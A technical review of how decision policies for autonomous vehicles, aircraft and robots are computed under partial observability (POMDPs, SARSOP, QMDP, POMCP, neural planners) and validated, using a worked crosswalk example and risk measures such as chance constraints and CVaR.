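# Validating Decision Policies for Autonomous Systems Under Uncertainty

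## Background: decisions in sequence when the state is uncertain

Autonomous aircraft, cars and robots make decisions in sequence, and each action changes the situation for the next decision. A policy is the rule that maps what the system knows at each moment to an action, such as braking, climbing or waiting. Validating a policy means gathering evidence, before the system enters service, that the policy will do its job safely in its intended setting. The subject draws on two bodies of work, one on computing good policies from a model of an uncertain world and the other on finding out how a policy fails and how often.

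*Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022) distinguishes four sources of uncertainty: the effects of the system's own actions, the model of the problem, the true state of the world, and the behaviour of other agents. Aircraft collision avoidance, one of the book's examples, involves several of these. Transponders give the positions of other aircraft with limited accuracy, pilots vary in how quickly and how fully they follow an alert, and the future behaviour of the other aircraft is uncertain.

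For most purposes here, the important distinction is between uncertainty about the present state and uncertainty about what happens next. Whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked truck is uncertainty about the present state, and a sensor with a better view would settle it. A better view helps much less in predicting whether a pedestrian in plain view will step off the kerb.

### Decision processes and beliefs

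A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system that always knows its current state but is uncertain what state its actions will lead to. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Since the system always knows its state, a policy can simply assign an action to each state.

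In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the system does not know the state, so its policy must choose actions from other information. After action a leads to state s′, the system receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). The latest observation alone is not enough. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot in an office building that relied on it would take the same action in every corridor that looks the same. The most probable state is not enough either, because it leaves out how uncertain the system is, and a lost robot may do best to look for a landmark first.

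The standard solution is to maintain a belief, b, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given all observations and actions so far. If the model is correct, the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the full history contains no further information about the present state. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) point out in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* that the belief also has the practical advantage of staying the same size as the history grows. A policy for a POMDP therefore maps beliefs to actions. Such a policy can give up some progress now to gain information that is useful later. In one example from Lauri and colleagues, a car at a junction without signals slows down to learn what the other road users intend, and gets through sooner as a result.

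After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts the next state by moving the old probabilities forward through the transition function. The factor in front of it weights each predicted state by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one.

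Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and the robot stays put if it runs into the end of the row. The robot starts with probability one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4, moves east, and does not observe the goal. Based on the move alone, the goal cell would have probability one third. Not observing the goal rules out that cell, and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells 1, 2 and 4. If the robot moves east again and still does not observe the goal, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.736.

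### The crosswalk example

From here on, we use a smaller example with fixed numbers. A car nears a crosswalk where a truck blocks part of the view. A hidden pedestrian is present with probability 0.1. The sensor detects a pedestrian with probability 0.8 if one is present, and gives a false alarm with probability 0.05 if the crosswalk is empty. Any pedestrian stays in place while the readings come in, so the prediction step leaves the probability unchanged and only the weighting step updates it.

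| Readings | Weight if present | Weight if absent | Belief that a pedestrian is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alarm | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.64 |
| Silent | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.023 |
| Silent, silent | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.855 × 0.95 = 0.812 | 0.0049 |
| One alarm, one silent | 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 | 0.045 × 0.95 = 0.043 | 0.27 |

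Each belief is the first weight divided by the sum of the two. The sensor is sixteen times as likely to sound for a pedestrian as for an empty crosswalk, but empty crosswalks are nine times as common as occupied ones, so an alarm raises the belief only to 0.64.

The figure of 0.0049 assumes that the two silent readings are independent. If the truck causes both, the second reading carries no new information, and the belief should stay at 0.023, nearly five times higher. A wrong sensor model causes a similar error. If the sensor detects a half-hidden pedestrian only half the time, one silent reading should leave the belief at 0.055, but a car that still assumes a detection rate of 0.8 will compute 0.023, less than half of that. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray warn that the update depends on accurate transition and observation models. They recommend simpler models with more widely spread distributions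 when designers do not know these well, to guard against overconfidence.

With two possible states, the arithmetic is simple. Real states include positions, speeds and intentions, so the belief needs a compact form. A Kalman filter keeps only a mean and a covariance, which is exact if the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian. It cannot represent the belief that a robot is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A particle filter can, because it stores the belief as a collection of sample states. It moves each sample forward at random, then resamples them according to how well they explain the observation. Many current robots do not keep an exact belief. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that instead maintain a map, a scene graph (a record of objects and how they relate) or a memory buffer. These summaries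 need not contain probabilities and may omit information the decision needs.

### Validation and verification

The outcome can be bad even when the belief is correct. If the readings are independent, a pedestrian is present and the sensor misses them both times in 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004 of approaches, or one in 250. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what the car then does and what people expect of it, and neither can be determined from the belief alone.

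Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which is checking whether it does its job safely in its intended setting. NASA's *Product Validation*, part of the agency's systems engineering guidance, describes verification as showing that "the product was done right" and validation as showing that "the right product was done".

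A system can pass the first and fail the second. For example, a car required to start braking within half a second of any alarm might do so in every test and still hit a pedestrian for whom no alarm sounded. To avoid this, NASA advises working out early, with the eventual users, how and where the system will operate, because late redesign is expensive and has sometimes ended projects.

The meanings of "verification" and "validation" overlap in the research literature, where "formal verification" means a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a property whatever disturbances occur. The proof applies to a model of the car and the road, so validation is still needed to check whether the model and the property fit the real road.

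### The validation problem

The methods for answering that question come from several fields, including optimisation, robot path planning, statistics and formal logic. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) puts many of them into one notation. ("Cyber-physical" means that software and physical machinery interact over time.) The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Moss, publication date November 2026) gives a unified treatment at book length. According to Penguin Random House, it first shows how to formulate validation problems in a common structure, then covers methods that sample possible runs, followed by formal methods, explanation of failures and monitoring in operation.

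The common structure has five parts. The system under test is the policy, together with the perception and control software around it. The environment is everything the system interacts with, here the road, the truck and the pedestrian. Disturbances are the random elements of the environment that a tester can vary, such as the presence of the pedestrian or the errors of the sensor. A trajectory is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one full run. The specification, written ψ, is the requirement a trajectory must satisfy, for instance that the car never touches the pedestrian. Later sections express such requirements in temporal logic. A failure is any trajectory that violates the specification.

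With the system and the environment fixed, a whole sequence of disturbances x determines the trajectory f(x). The disturbance model p(x) gives the probability of that sequence in real operation, and engineers build it from data or expert knowledge. It is separate from the model inside the car. If a team copies the car's sensor model into its tests, the tests will not reveal a mistake in that model.

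Corso and colleagues define three tasks in these terms. Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

Failure probability estimation asks how often failures occur, with I equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E the average over disturbances from p:

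P(fail) = E( I{f(x) ∉ ψ} )

The crosswalk example shows how much the answers can differ. For illustration, a crude policy might take two independent readings and brake only if the belief then exceeds 0.5. According to the table, one alarm and one silent reading give a belief of 0.27, so the car brakes only after two alarms. A failure here means that the car drives on with a pedestrian present. Falsification might return the case of two silent readings, which has probability 0.004, and the team might blame the sensor. The most likely failures are the two sequences with one alarm and one silent reading, at 0.016 each. In both, the sensor did detect the pedestrian, and the fault is in the threshold. The failure probability is the sum over all three sequences, 0.036.

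The tasks are also useful at different stages of development. Falsification helps a team that is still fixing its design find failure modes it had not thought of. Certification requires the probability of failure, because for many systems no design avoids failure altogether.

How a tester validates a system depends on what the tester can know about its internals. White-box methods use an explicit description of the system and, where they succeed, can prove that no failure exists. Because they consider every possible execution, they are often impractical for large systems. Black-box methods only apply disturbances and record the system's outputs. They work on almost anything, including software whose code the tester may not see, but passing many tests only raises confidence in a system's safety and does not prove it. Grey-box methods fall between the two. These labels describe the method as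 well as the system. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can formally analyse the weights of a small neural network, while a network with millions of weights is, for practical purposes, a black box even to its makers. Corso's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), applies the black-box approach to a rule-based driving policy at a crosswalk with a pedestrian, much like the one in this report.

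### Why sequences are harder to test than single predictions

A classifier that labels photographs can be wrong about one photograph without affecting the next. Its testers can count its mistakes on a fixed set of examples and expect about the same error rate in use, provided the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. A policy breaks this condition because its actions help determine its later inputs.

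In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that a policy that learns by copying an expert may, after one mistake, face observations that never occurred in the expert's demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another. For example, when a car drifts slightly towards the kerb, its cameras record the road from an angle that a careful driver's recordings do not contain.

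The gap between a copied policy's error on the expert's data and its error when it is in control depends on the problem. Earlier theory for discrete choices, such as moves in chess, showed that this gap grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that it can grow exponentially, even in a system that damps out small disturbances by itself. This worst-case result covers smooth, deterministic policies that learn from recordings alone, and the problem lessens when the demonstrations are varied enough. Still, a very small error on recorded data does not guarantee a small error on the road.

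Driving research has directly compared open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test replays recorded traffic and scores the path a planner proposes, but that path does not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls a simulated car, so its decisions change the situations it faces later. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, with those from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. Across the eight methods with complete data on both, the rank correlation between overall scores was 0.90, although some methods ranked differently on the two. The collision component of the open-loop score had a much weaker correlation, at 0.45. Earlier work had found no reliable relation between distance from the expert's path and closed-loop driving performance.

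Eight methods is a small sample, but a correlation of 0.90 is high enough to make the open-loop test useful for screening. It cannot replace the closed-loop test, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains why. The open-loop test scores a policy in situations the expert reached, while the closed-loop test scores it in situations the policy itself brought about. Other road users in a recording also do not react to the policy, so a planner that cuts in front of someone may never face the consequences.

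Validation is also difficult because each additional sensor reading doubles the number of possible runs. The crosswalk with two readings has only eight combinations of pedestrian and sensor output, which are easy to check. If the sensor reports ten times a second for ten seconds, the readings alone allow 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 10³⁰, without counting the pedestrian's possible movements. Most of these sequences are harmless, and the dangerous ones may require several errors in a row. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a conference talk on the textbook's methods, gives the example of two aircraft on a collision course, where a series of observation errors causes the avoidance controller to crash. A test that injects one error at a time could miss that failure. Random testing may miss it too, since validation often comes late in development, when the remaining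 failures can be extremely rare.

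## Computing the policy, and what each method leaves to be tested

A policy has far more possible runs than anyone can test, so it helps a tester to know which algorithm produced it. An algorithm that samples too few futures makes different mistakes from one that wrongly estimates the value of gathering information before acting. The main algorithms are all designed to solve the same equation but differ in what they approximate.

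### Planning over beliefs

Because the belief is a sufficient statistic, a planner can treat it as the state. Kaelbling and colleagues call the resulting problem a belief MDP. The value V(b) of a belief is the highest expected sum of future rewards that any policy can earn from it, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

The first sum is the expected immediate reward of action a. The second runs over every observation o that could follow and weights the value of the updated belief b′ by the probability of that observation. The discount factor is γ. Once a planner has V, the policy is to take the action that attains the maximum. The equation needs no separate term for gathering information, because taking a reading that brings no immediate reward can still lead to beliefs with a higher value.

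Even with two possible states there are infinitely many beliefs, so no table can list V for each of them. Smallwood and Sondik got around this in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) by proving that V is piecewise linear and convex when a finite number of steps remains.

Kaelbling and colleagues explain the result with policy trees. A policy tree is a complete plan for the remaining steps, with a first action and a branch for each observation that might follow. Each tree has a fixed expected value α(s) for each true state s. Under a belief b, its value is the average Σₛ b(s) α(s), which is linear in b. There are finitely many trees, and V is the value of the best one at each belief, so the graph of V is the upper surface of a finite set of flat pieces. Solvers store each piece as a list of the numbers α(s), called an alpha vector, together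 with the first action of its tree.

### The best plan at the crosswalk

Suppose the penalty is 1000 for a collision, 10 for stopping, which is safe, and 1 for each reading, and the car can take at most two readings. The planner now minimises the total penalty, without discounting, and works backwards from the last decision.

With no readings left, driving on has an expected loss of 1000 times the belief, so it beats stopping only if the belief is below 0.01. After two silent readings, the belief is 0.0049, so the car drives on, with an expected loss of 4.90. After one silent reading and one alarm, the belief is 0.27, so the car stops.

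After a silent first reading, with one reading left, the belief is 0.023. Driving on would cost 22.9 and stopping 10. A second reading will be silent with probability 0.933, so taking it costs 1 + 0.933 × 4.90 + 0.067 × 10 = 6.24, the lowest of the three. If the first reading was an alarm, the car stops at once, because it would stop whatever a second reading showed.

The first reading is an alarm with probability 0.125, so the expected cost of the whole plan is 1 + 0.125 × 10 + 0.875 × 6.24 = 7.71, against 10 for stopping immediately. The first reading is worth taking only because a second can follow. If the car could take just one reading, it would have to stop even after silence, so the reading would add to the cost without changing the decision.

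Other plans are better at other starting beliefs. Five of them make up the exact value function:

| Plan | Cost if a pedestrian is present | Cost if absent | Best for starting beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 1000 | 0 | below 0.0017 |
| Look, look again after an alarm, stop only after two alarms | 368.2 | 1.075 | 0.0017 to 0.0027 |
| Look once, go if silent | 209 | 1.5 | 0.0027 to 0.0089 |
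| Look, look again if silent, go only after two silent readings | 50.8 | 2.925 | 0.0089 to 0.148 |
| Stop at once | 10 | 10 | above 0.148 |

Each row is an alpha vector. A plan's cost at belief b is b times the first number plus (1 − b) times the second, so plotting cost against b gives a straight line. The planner chooses the plan whose line is lowest at the current belief.

The best plan still hits a pedestrian in one approach in 250, and those collisions account for 4 of its expected cost of 7.71. Minimising expected cost does not cap the collision rate, so some planners add a chance constraint or minimise the average loss in the worst cases. If a collision cost more than about 1,570, stopping at once would be best. If the truck blocks the sensor both times, so that the second reading merely repeats the first, the original plan hits a pedestrian in one approach in 50 and its true expected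 cost is 23.1. Treating the two readings as independent is then a mistake in the sensor model, so it can affect every method below.

### Why exact planning does not scale

With three actions and two observations, there are 27 policy trees of two steps, 2,187 of three and more than 14 million of four. Exact algorithms discard any tree that others match or beat at every belief, and in practice few remain. But the simplest exact algorithm must generate the candidates at each step before it can discard any, and their number grows exponentially with the number of possible observations.

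When there is no last step, V stays convex but may have infinitely many pieces. If future rewards are discounted, the value function for a long enough finite horizon approximates V as closely as needed. The best policy is sometimes still simple. In a standard example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it (a penalty of 100) and one with a reward of 10. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. The best long-run policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard on one side two more times than on the other, then open the other door. A small counter can carry out this policy without computing any belief, and a tester could check all its states.

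Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size, a class that includes all of NP. If the system can see the state, the same planning problem takes only polynomial time. *Offline Belief State Planning*, a chapter of the textbook by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, notes that the general problem is undecidable over an infinite horizon, which means that no algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some policy exceeds a given value. These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are easier, but planners for large problems have to approximate.

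### Point-based methods

Point-based methods compute alpha vectors only at a sample of beliefs. The basic operation, called a backup, improves the value function at one belief b:

1. For each action and observation, compute the updated belief and find the stored alpha vector with the highest value there.
2. For each action, combine the vectors found for its observations with the immediate reward into one new vector.
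3. Keep the new vector that has the highest value at b.

The new vector gives a value at every belief, so an update at one belief also improves the policy at nearby beliefs. If the stored vectors start as a lower bound on the optimal value, they remain a lower bound after each update.

The choice of beliefs matters most. A robot on a 10 × 10 grid has a 100-dimensional belief space, and a sample spread evenly over it would be far too sparse. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) concentrates on the beliefs that a system would reach from a given start if it acted optimally. These aren't known in advance, so the algorithm approximates them progressively by growing a tree from the starting belief. At each node, it follows the action with the highest upper bound on its value and the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds. It then performs backups along the tree and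 prunes unnecessary beliefs and vectors. It stops when the gap at the starting belief is small enough or time runs out. Point-based methods could solve problems with hundreds of states in seconds, whereas exact methods had needed hours for a dozen states.

The tester receives a fixed file of alpha vectors, so the same belief always gives the same action and failures are easy to reproduce. If the model is right, the gap between the bounds also limits how much better any other policy could do from the initial belief. In practice the upper bound is often loose. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, gave SARSOP a better initial bound, and it closed the gap faster on a wide range of problems.

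Faults are most likely at beliefs that the solver never sampled. If engineers compute a policy for streets where the starting belief is 0.1 and the car then drives past a school where the belief should be 0.3, the optimality gap no longer applies. The same can happen when a safety driver or another controller overrides an action and leaves the system in a situation its own policy would have avoided. Some test runs should start from such beliefs.

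### The QMDP approximation

QMDP, which goes back to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, avoids planning over beliefs altogether. It first solves the ordinary MDP, as if the system could always see the state, and stores the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state. In operation, it averages these values over the current belief and takes the action with the highest average:

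a = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

This amounts to assuming that the system will know the state after its next step. At the crosswalk, QMDP counts a cost of 1 for looking, then 10 for stopping if there is a pedestrian and 0 if there is none. Its estimate of the expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.0, while the best possible plan has an expected cost of 7.71.

The policy is much better than the forecast. It correctly looks first. After an alarm, the estimated cost of another look is 1 + 0.64 × 10 = 7.4, below the 10 for stopping, so the policy takes a pointless second reading before it stops. Its true cost is 7.84, barely above the optimum.

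A small change to the options can make QMDP fail. Suppose the car may also wait with the sensor off instead of taking a reading, at the same cost of 1. QMDP assumes that the state becomes clear after any action, so it rates this blind wait at 2.0 too. If the software breaks the tie in favor of the blind wait, the car waits twice without getting a reading and then stops, for a total cost of 12.

Krale and colleagues give an example with no tie to break. An agent must guess which of two equally likely states it is in, and earns 1 if it is right. It can also wait, which reveals nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. The best policy is to guess at once, for an expected reward of 0.5. With a discount factor of at least 0.9, QMDP gives waiting a value of at least 0.9, so the agent waits forever. A refinement called the fast informed bound assumes that the state becomes visible one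 step late, but it still gives waiting a value of at least 0.72. Hauskrecht proved in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2000) that this bound is at least as tight as QMDP's, and that neither underestimates the value of the best policy.

With QMDP, the tester receives a table of values and separate software that estimates the belief. The table's forecasts are too optimistic to serve as evidence of safety. The first scenarios to try are those where the system should give something up to gain information, for example by slowing down to see past an obstacle. QMDP does well when good information arrives without the system having to seek it. The aircraft collision avoidance family ACAS X uses QMDP in flight, with a table solved in advance.

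In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) used the ACAS X approach to build a system that issues only advisories to speed up or slow down. Discretizing its seven state variables produced up to about 15.6 billion states. In simulated encounters based on nine months of US radar data, the risk of a near mid-air collision was 6 to 69 times higher than with systems that use turns or climbs. Two aircraft meeting head-on at the same height will collide no matter how much one slows down. The policy was optimal for its available actions, but none of them could resolve that encounter, so testers should also check whether the action set is adequate.

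### Online tree search

Online methods plan at each decision rather than computing a policy in advance. They search forward from the current belief, act, update the belief and search again. *Online Belief State Planning*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that this can work because the beliefs reachable from the current one are usually a small part of the whole belief space.

POMCP, which Silver and Veness published in 2010, builds its search tree by repeated simulation. Each simulation draws a possible state from the belief and moves down the tree. At each node, it chooses the action with the highest sum of average return so far and a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often, then draws the next state and observation at random from the model. When it reaches a new node, it follows a simple default policy to roughly estimate the node's value, then updates the averages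 along its path. After thousands of simulations, the system takes the first action with the highest average return.

DESPOT, which Somani and colleagues published in 2013, instead fixes a set of scenarios at the start. A scenario is a starting state with a stream of random numbers that determines the outcome of every later chance event. The tree contains only observations that occur in at least one scenario. The search uses upper and lower bounds on the value to skip unpromising branches.

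The program's choices depend on chance and on computing time, and too few samples can hide a rare danger. Suppose a planner at the crosswalk has had one silent reading, so it believes a pedestrian is present with probability 0.023, and it draws 100 possible states. In about one decision in ten, none of those states contains a pedestrian. The planner then estimates the cost of driving on as zero, and the car goes without a second look, though the true expected cost is 22.9. With 500 samples, this happens about once in 100,000 decisions. A fast workstation can draw more samples in the same time, so a test there could miss a fault that is common on the car's slower computer. Tests should use the real hardware and time limit, and repeat each decision many times from the same belief.

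Particle filters, which many online planners use to represent the belief, can fail in a related way. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) describes how repeated resampling concentrates the samples on a few distinct states. If no sample containing a pedestrian survives, and the pedestrian does not move, further resampling cannot restore such a sample. Long runs are more likely than short ones to reveal this failure.

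### Search with neural networks

The default policies and bounds in tree search are usually designed by hand for each problem. BetaZero (Moss et al., 2024) replaces them with two neural networks trained on the planner's own searches. One guides which actions the search explores, and the other estimates the value of a belief at the edge of the tree. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) applies neural networks to point-based offline planning.

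A network needs the belief as a list of numbers, and BetaZero uses the mean and standard deviation of the sampled states. Solinas and colleagues show that this summary can miss differences that affect how useful an action is. In their example, two cells may each hold a hidden object. In one belief exactly one cell is occupied, and in the other either both are or neither is. Each cell is occupied half the time in both beliefs, so the summaries are identical, but an action that helps only when both cells are occupied is useless in the first belief and useful in the second. Their planner, BETS, learns a richer summary and can generate new samples from it.

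They compared it with BetaZero, DESPOT and two related planners without networks, POMCPOW (a version of POMCP for large observation spaces) and AdaOPS (which, like DESPOT, searches fixed scenarios). In RockSample, a robot must work out which of 15 or 20 rocks are worth collecting. In LightDark, an agent on a line can locate itself well only near a light. PocMan is a maze game with partly hidden ghosts. The table gives average returns, where higher is better:

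| Task | BETS | BetaZero | AdaOPS | DESPOT | POMCPOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 15 rocks | 20.78 | 19.79 | 21.45 | 19.45 | 11.45 |
| RockSample, 20 rocks | 14.97 | 11.30 | 10.77 | 0.28 | 4.33 |
| LightDark, harder version | 13.01 | 14.43 | 3.18 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| PocMan, large maze | 78.95 | 69.87 | not run | 60.49 | 39.91 |

DESPOT's return fell sharply when the number of rocks rose from 15 to 20, largely because its hand-made upper bound took too much computation and had to be replaced with a crude constant. So a planner that passes on a small problem may fail on a slightly larger one. BetaZero did best in LightDark, where a mean and a standard deviation describe the belief well.

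With these planners, the tester receives trained networks, usually used within a search. BETS can also act without the search, and its policy network alone scored higher on RockSample with 20 rocks and on PocMan than any of the other planners did with search. The vehicle may therefore run the network alone to save time, and that version needs its own tests. Things to test include different beliefs that the network cannot distinguish and situations that were rare in training. BETS learns from a simulator that reveals the true hidden state, so any error in the simulator can pass into its beliefs.

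Networks also have practical drawbacks. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) reports that engineers had compressed an aircraft avoidance table from gigabytes to megabytes by training a network to imitate it, but the network could not run once per second, which the system required. A single table for both turns and climbs would take terabytes, so designers keep two separate tables. Cone and colleagues trained one network to handle both. In simulation it took about 41 times as long as the tables, and still about 11 times as long after they had removed a lookahead feature and optimised the code. They had 10 million simulated encounters available but could use only some of them. With a fixed amount of computing time, a tester can run only about one eleventh as many tests on a policy that takes eleven times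 as long.

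## Limiting risk in the plan

A planner that minimises expected cost weights every disaster by its probability, so a rare enough disaster counts for little. At the crosswalk, the look-twice plan drives on after two silent readings, when the belief that a pedestrian is present is 0.0049, so it hits a pedestrian in 0.4% of approaches. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear only that the car does not crash on average.

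The simplest remedy is a larger penalty for collisions. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) proves that, without discounting, the policy with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest possible risk of failure as the failure penalty grows without limit. At the crosswalk, that policy is to stop every time. Once the penalty passes about 1,570, the collision rate drops from 0.4% to zero, and no penalty gives a rate in between, such as 0.1%. In larger problems the rate may fall in smaller steps, but designers still have to find the right penalty by trial and error.

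### Chance constraints

A chance constraint states the limit directly. The planner minimises expected cost subject to

P(failure at any step | b₀, π) ≤ Δ

where b₀ is the starting belief, π the policy and Δ the limit. The left-hand side is called the execution risk. Because the limit covers the whole run, the planner cannot judge an action on its own. As Ayton and Williams (2018) point out in *Vulcan*, the best action depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy.

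Suppose the limit at the crosswalk is 0.1%. Two silent readings are the most reassuring evidence the car can get, so any fixed plan that ever drives on has a collision rate of at least 0.4%. The best fixed plan within the limit is to stop at once, at a cost of 10. A randomised policy does better. The car follows the look-twice plan on a random 25% of approaches and stops at once on the other 75%:

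collision rate = 0.25 × 0.4% = 0.1%

expected cost = 0.25 × 7.71 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.43

An optimal policy for a constrained POMDP has the lowest expected cost of any policy within the risk limit. An ordinary POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not, as Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) note in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

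A safety system probably should not work this way. The 0.1% is an average over the random choice. Once the car has chosen to look twice, its collision rate is 0.4%, four times the limit. If engineers made the random choice once per vehicle instead of once per approach, a quarter of the fleet would exceed the limit permanently. Testers would also have to test both plans, and they would need a record of every random draw to reproduce a failure. Randomising saves 0.57 per approach, or about 6%, which seems too little to justify these drawbacks. The case for it is stronger when no fixed plan within the limit can do the job at all.

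### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint counts failures but ignores how bad they are. Majumdar and Pavone consider it suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for a range of losses. It amounts to a limit on the value at risk (VaR), the smallest cost z that the actual cost Z exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }

In one of their examples, one option costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a planner that minimises VaR picks the second.

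Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the tail instead:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E[max(Z − w, 0)] / α }

With α = 0.01, this is the average cost over the worst 1% of outcomes. With α = 1 it is the expected cost, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst case. Some papers label the same measure by 1 − α, so their "95%" refers to the worst 5% of outcomes.

If a car drives on after two silent readings, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of the 0.49% in which it hits a pedestrian, at a cost of 1000, and another 0.51% that cost nothing. Their average cost, the CVaR, is 490. Stopping always costs 10, so its CVaR is 10, and a CVaR planner stops. A 1% chance constraint applied after the same two readings would let the car drive on, because 0.49% is below 1%. A CVaR planner would also drive on if it averaged over the worst 50% of outcomes instead. At the start of the approach,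 the look-twice plan has a CVaR of 408 over the worst 1%, so a planner using that tail would stop without taking any readings.

### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone ask which risk measures are reasonable at all. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit ρ(Z) to cover a robot's uncertain costs Z, expressed in money. They then propose six axioms for ρ:

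| Axiom | Statement | Meaning for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that never costs more needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra cost adds exactly its own amount |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | A change of currency only rescales the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than two separate deposits |
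| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if the two costs rise and fall together | There is no discount if one robot cannot offset the other |
| Law invariance | Equal distributions have equal ρ | Only the costs and their probabilities matter |

Measures that satisfy the first four are called coherent. CVaR, expected cost and worst-case cost satisfy all six, while VaR fails subadditivity. The mean plus a multiple of the variance, a popular choice in robotics, fails even monotonicity. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first never costs more than the second, but its mean plus variance is higher (3.75 compared with 3.44), so a robot using this measure would choose the second.

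Any measure that satisfies all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs with different tails. The axioms do not determine the weights, so designers still have to decide how much of the tail to count. Majumdar and Pavone concede that subadditivity and comonotone additivity may not suit low-level control. A humanoid robot cannot treat keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze on a target as separate tasks, so it is unclear what a separate deposit for each would mean.

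### Planning against the worst model in a set

Every coherent measure is also an expected cost under the worst distribution p in some set 𝒫:

ρ(Z) = max over p in 𝒫 of E_p[Z]

For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. With α = 0.01, the probability of a pedestrian can rise from 0.0049 to 0.49, which gives 490 again. CVaR therefore also offers some protection against a wrong belief. If the truck caused both silent readings, the probability of a pedestrian should be 0.023, which is well within that range. But an outcome with probability zero in the model also has probability zero in every distribution in the set.

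A robust MDP applies the same idea to the transition model. Designers specify a set 𝒯(s, a) of possible transition distributions for each state and action, and the planner maximises the reward it can count on under the worst of them:

V(s) = maxₐ min over T in 𝒯(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′) V(s′) ]

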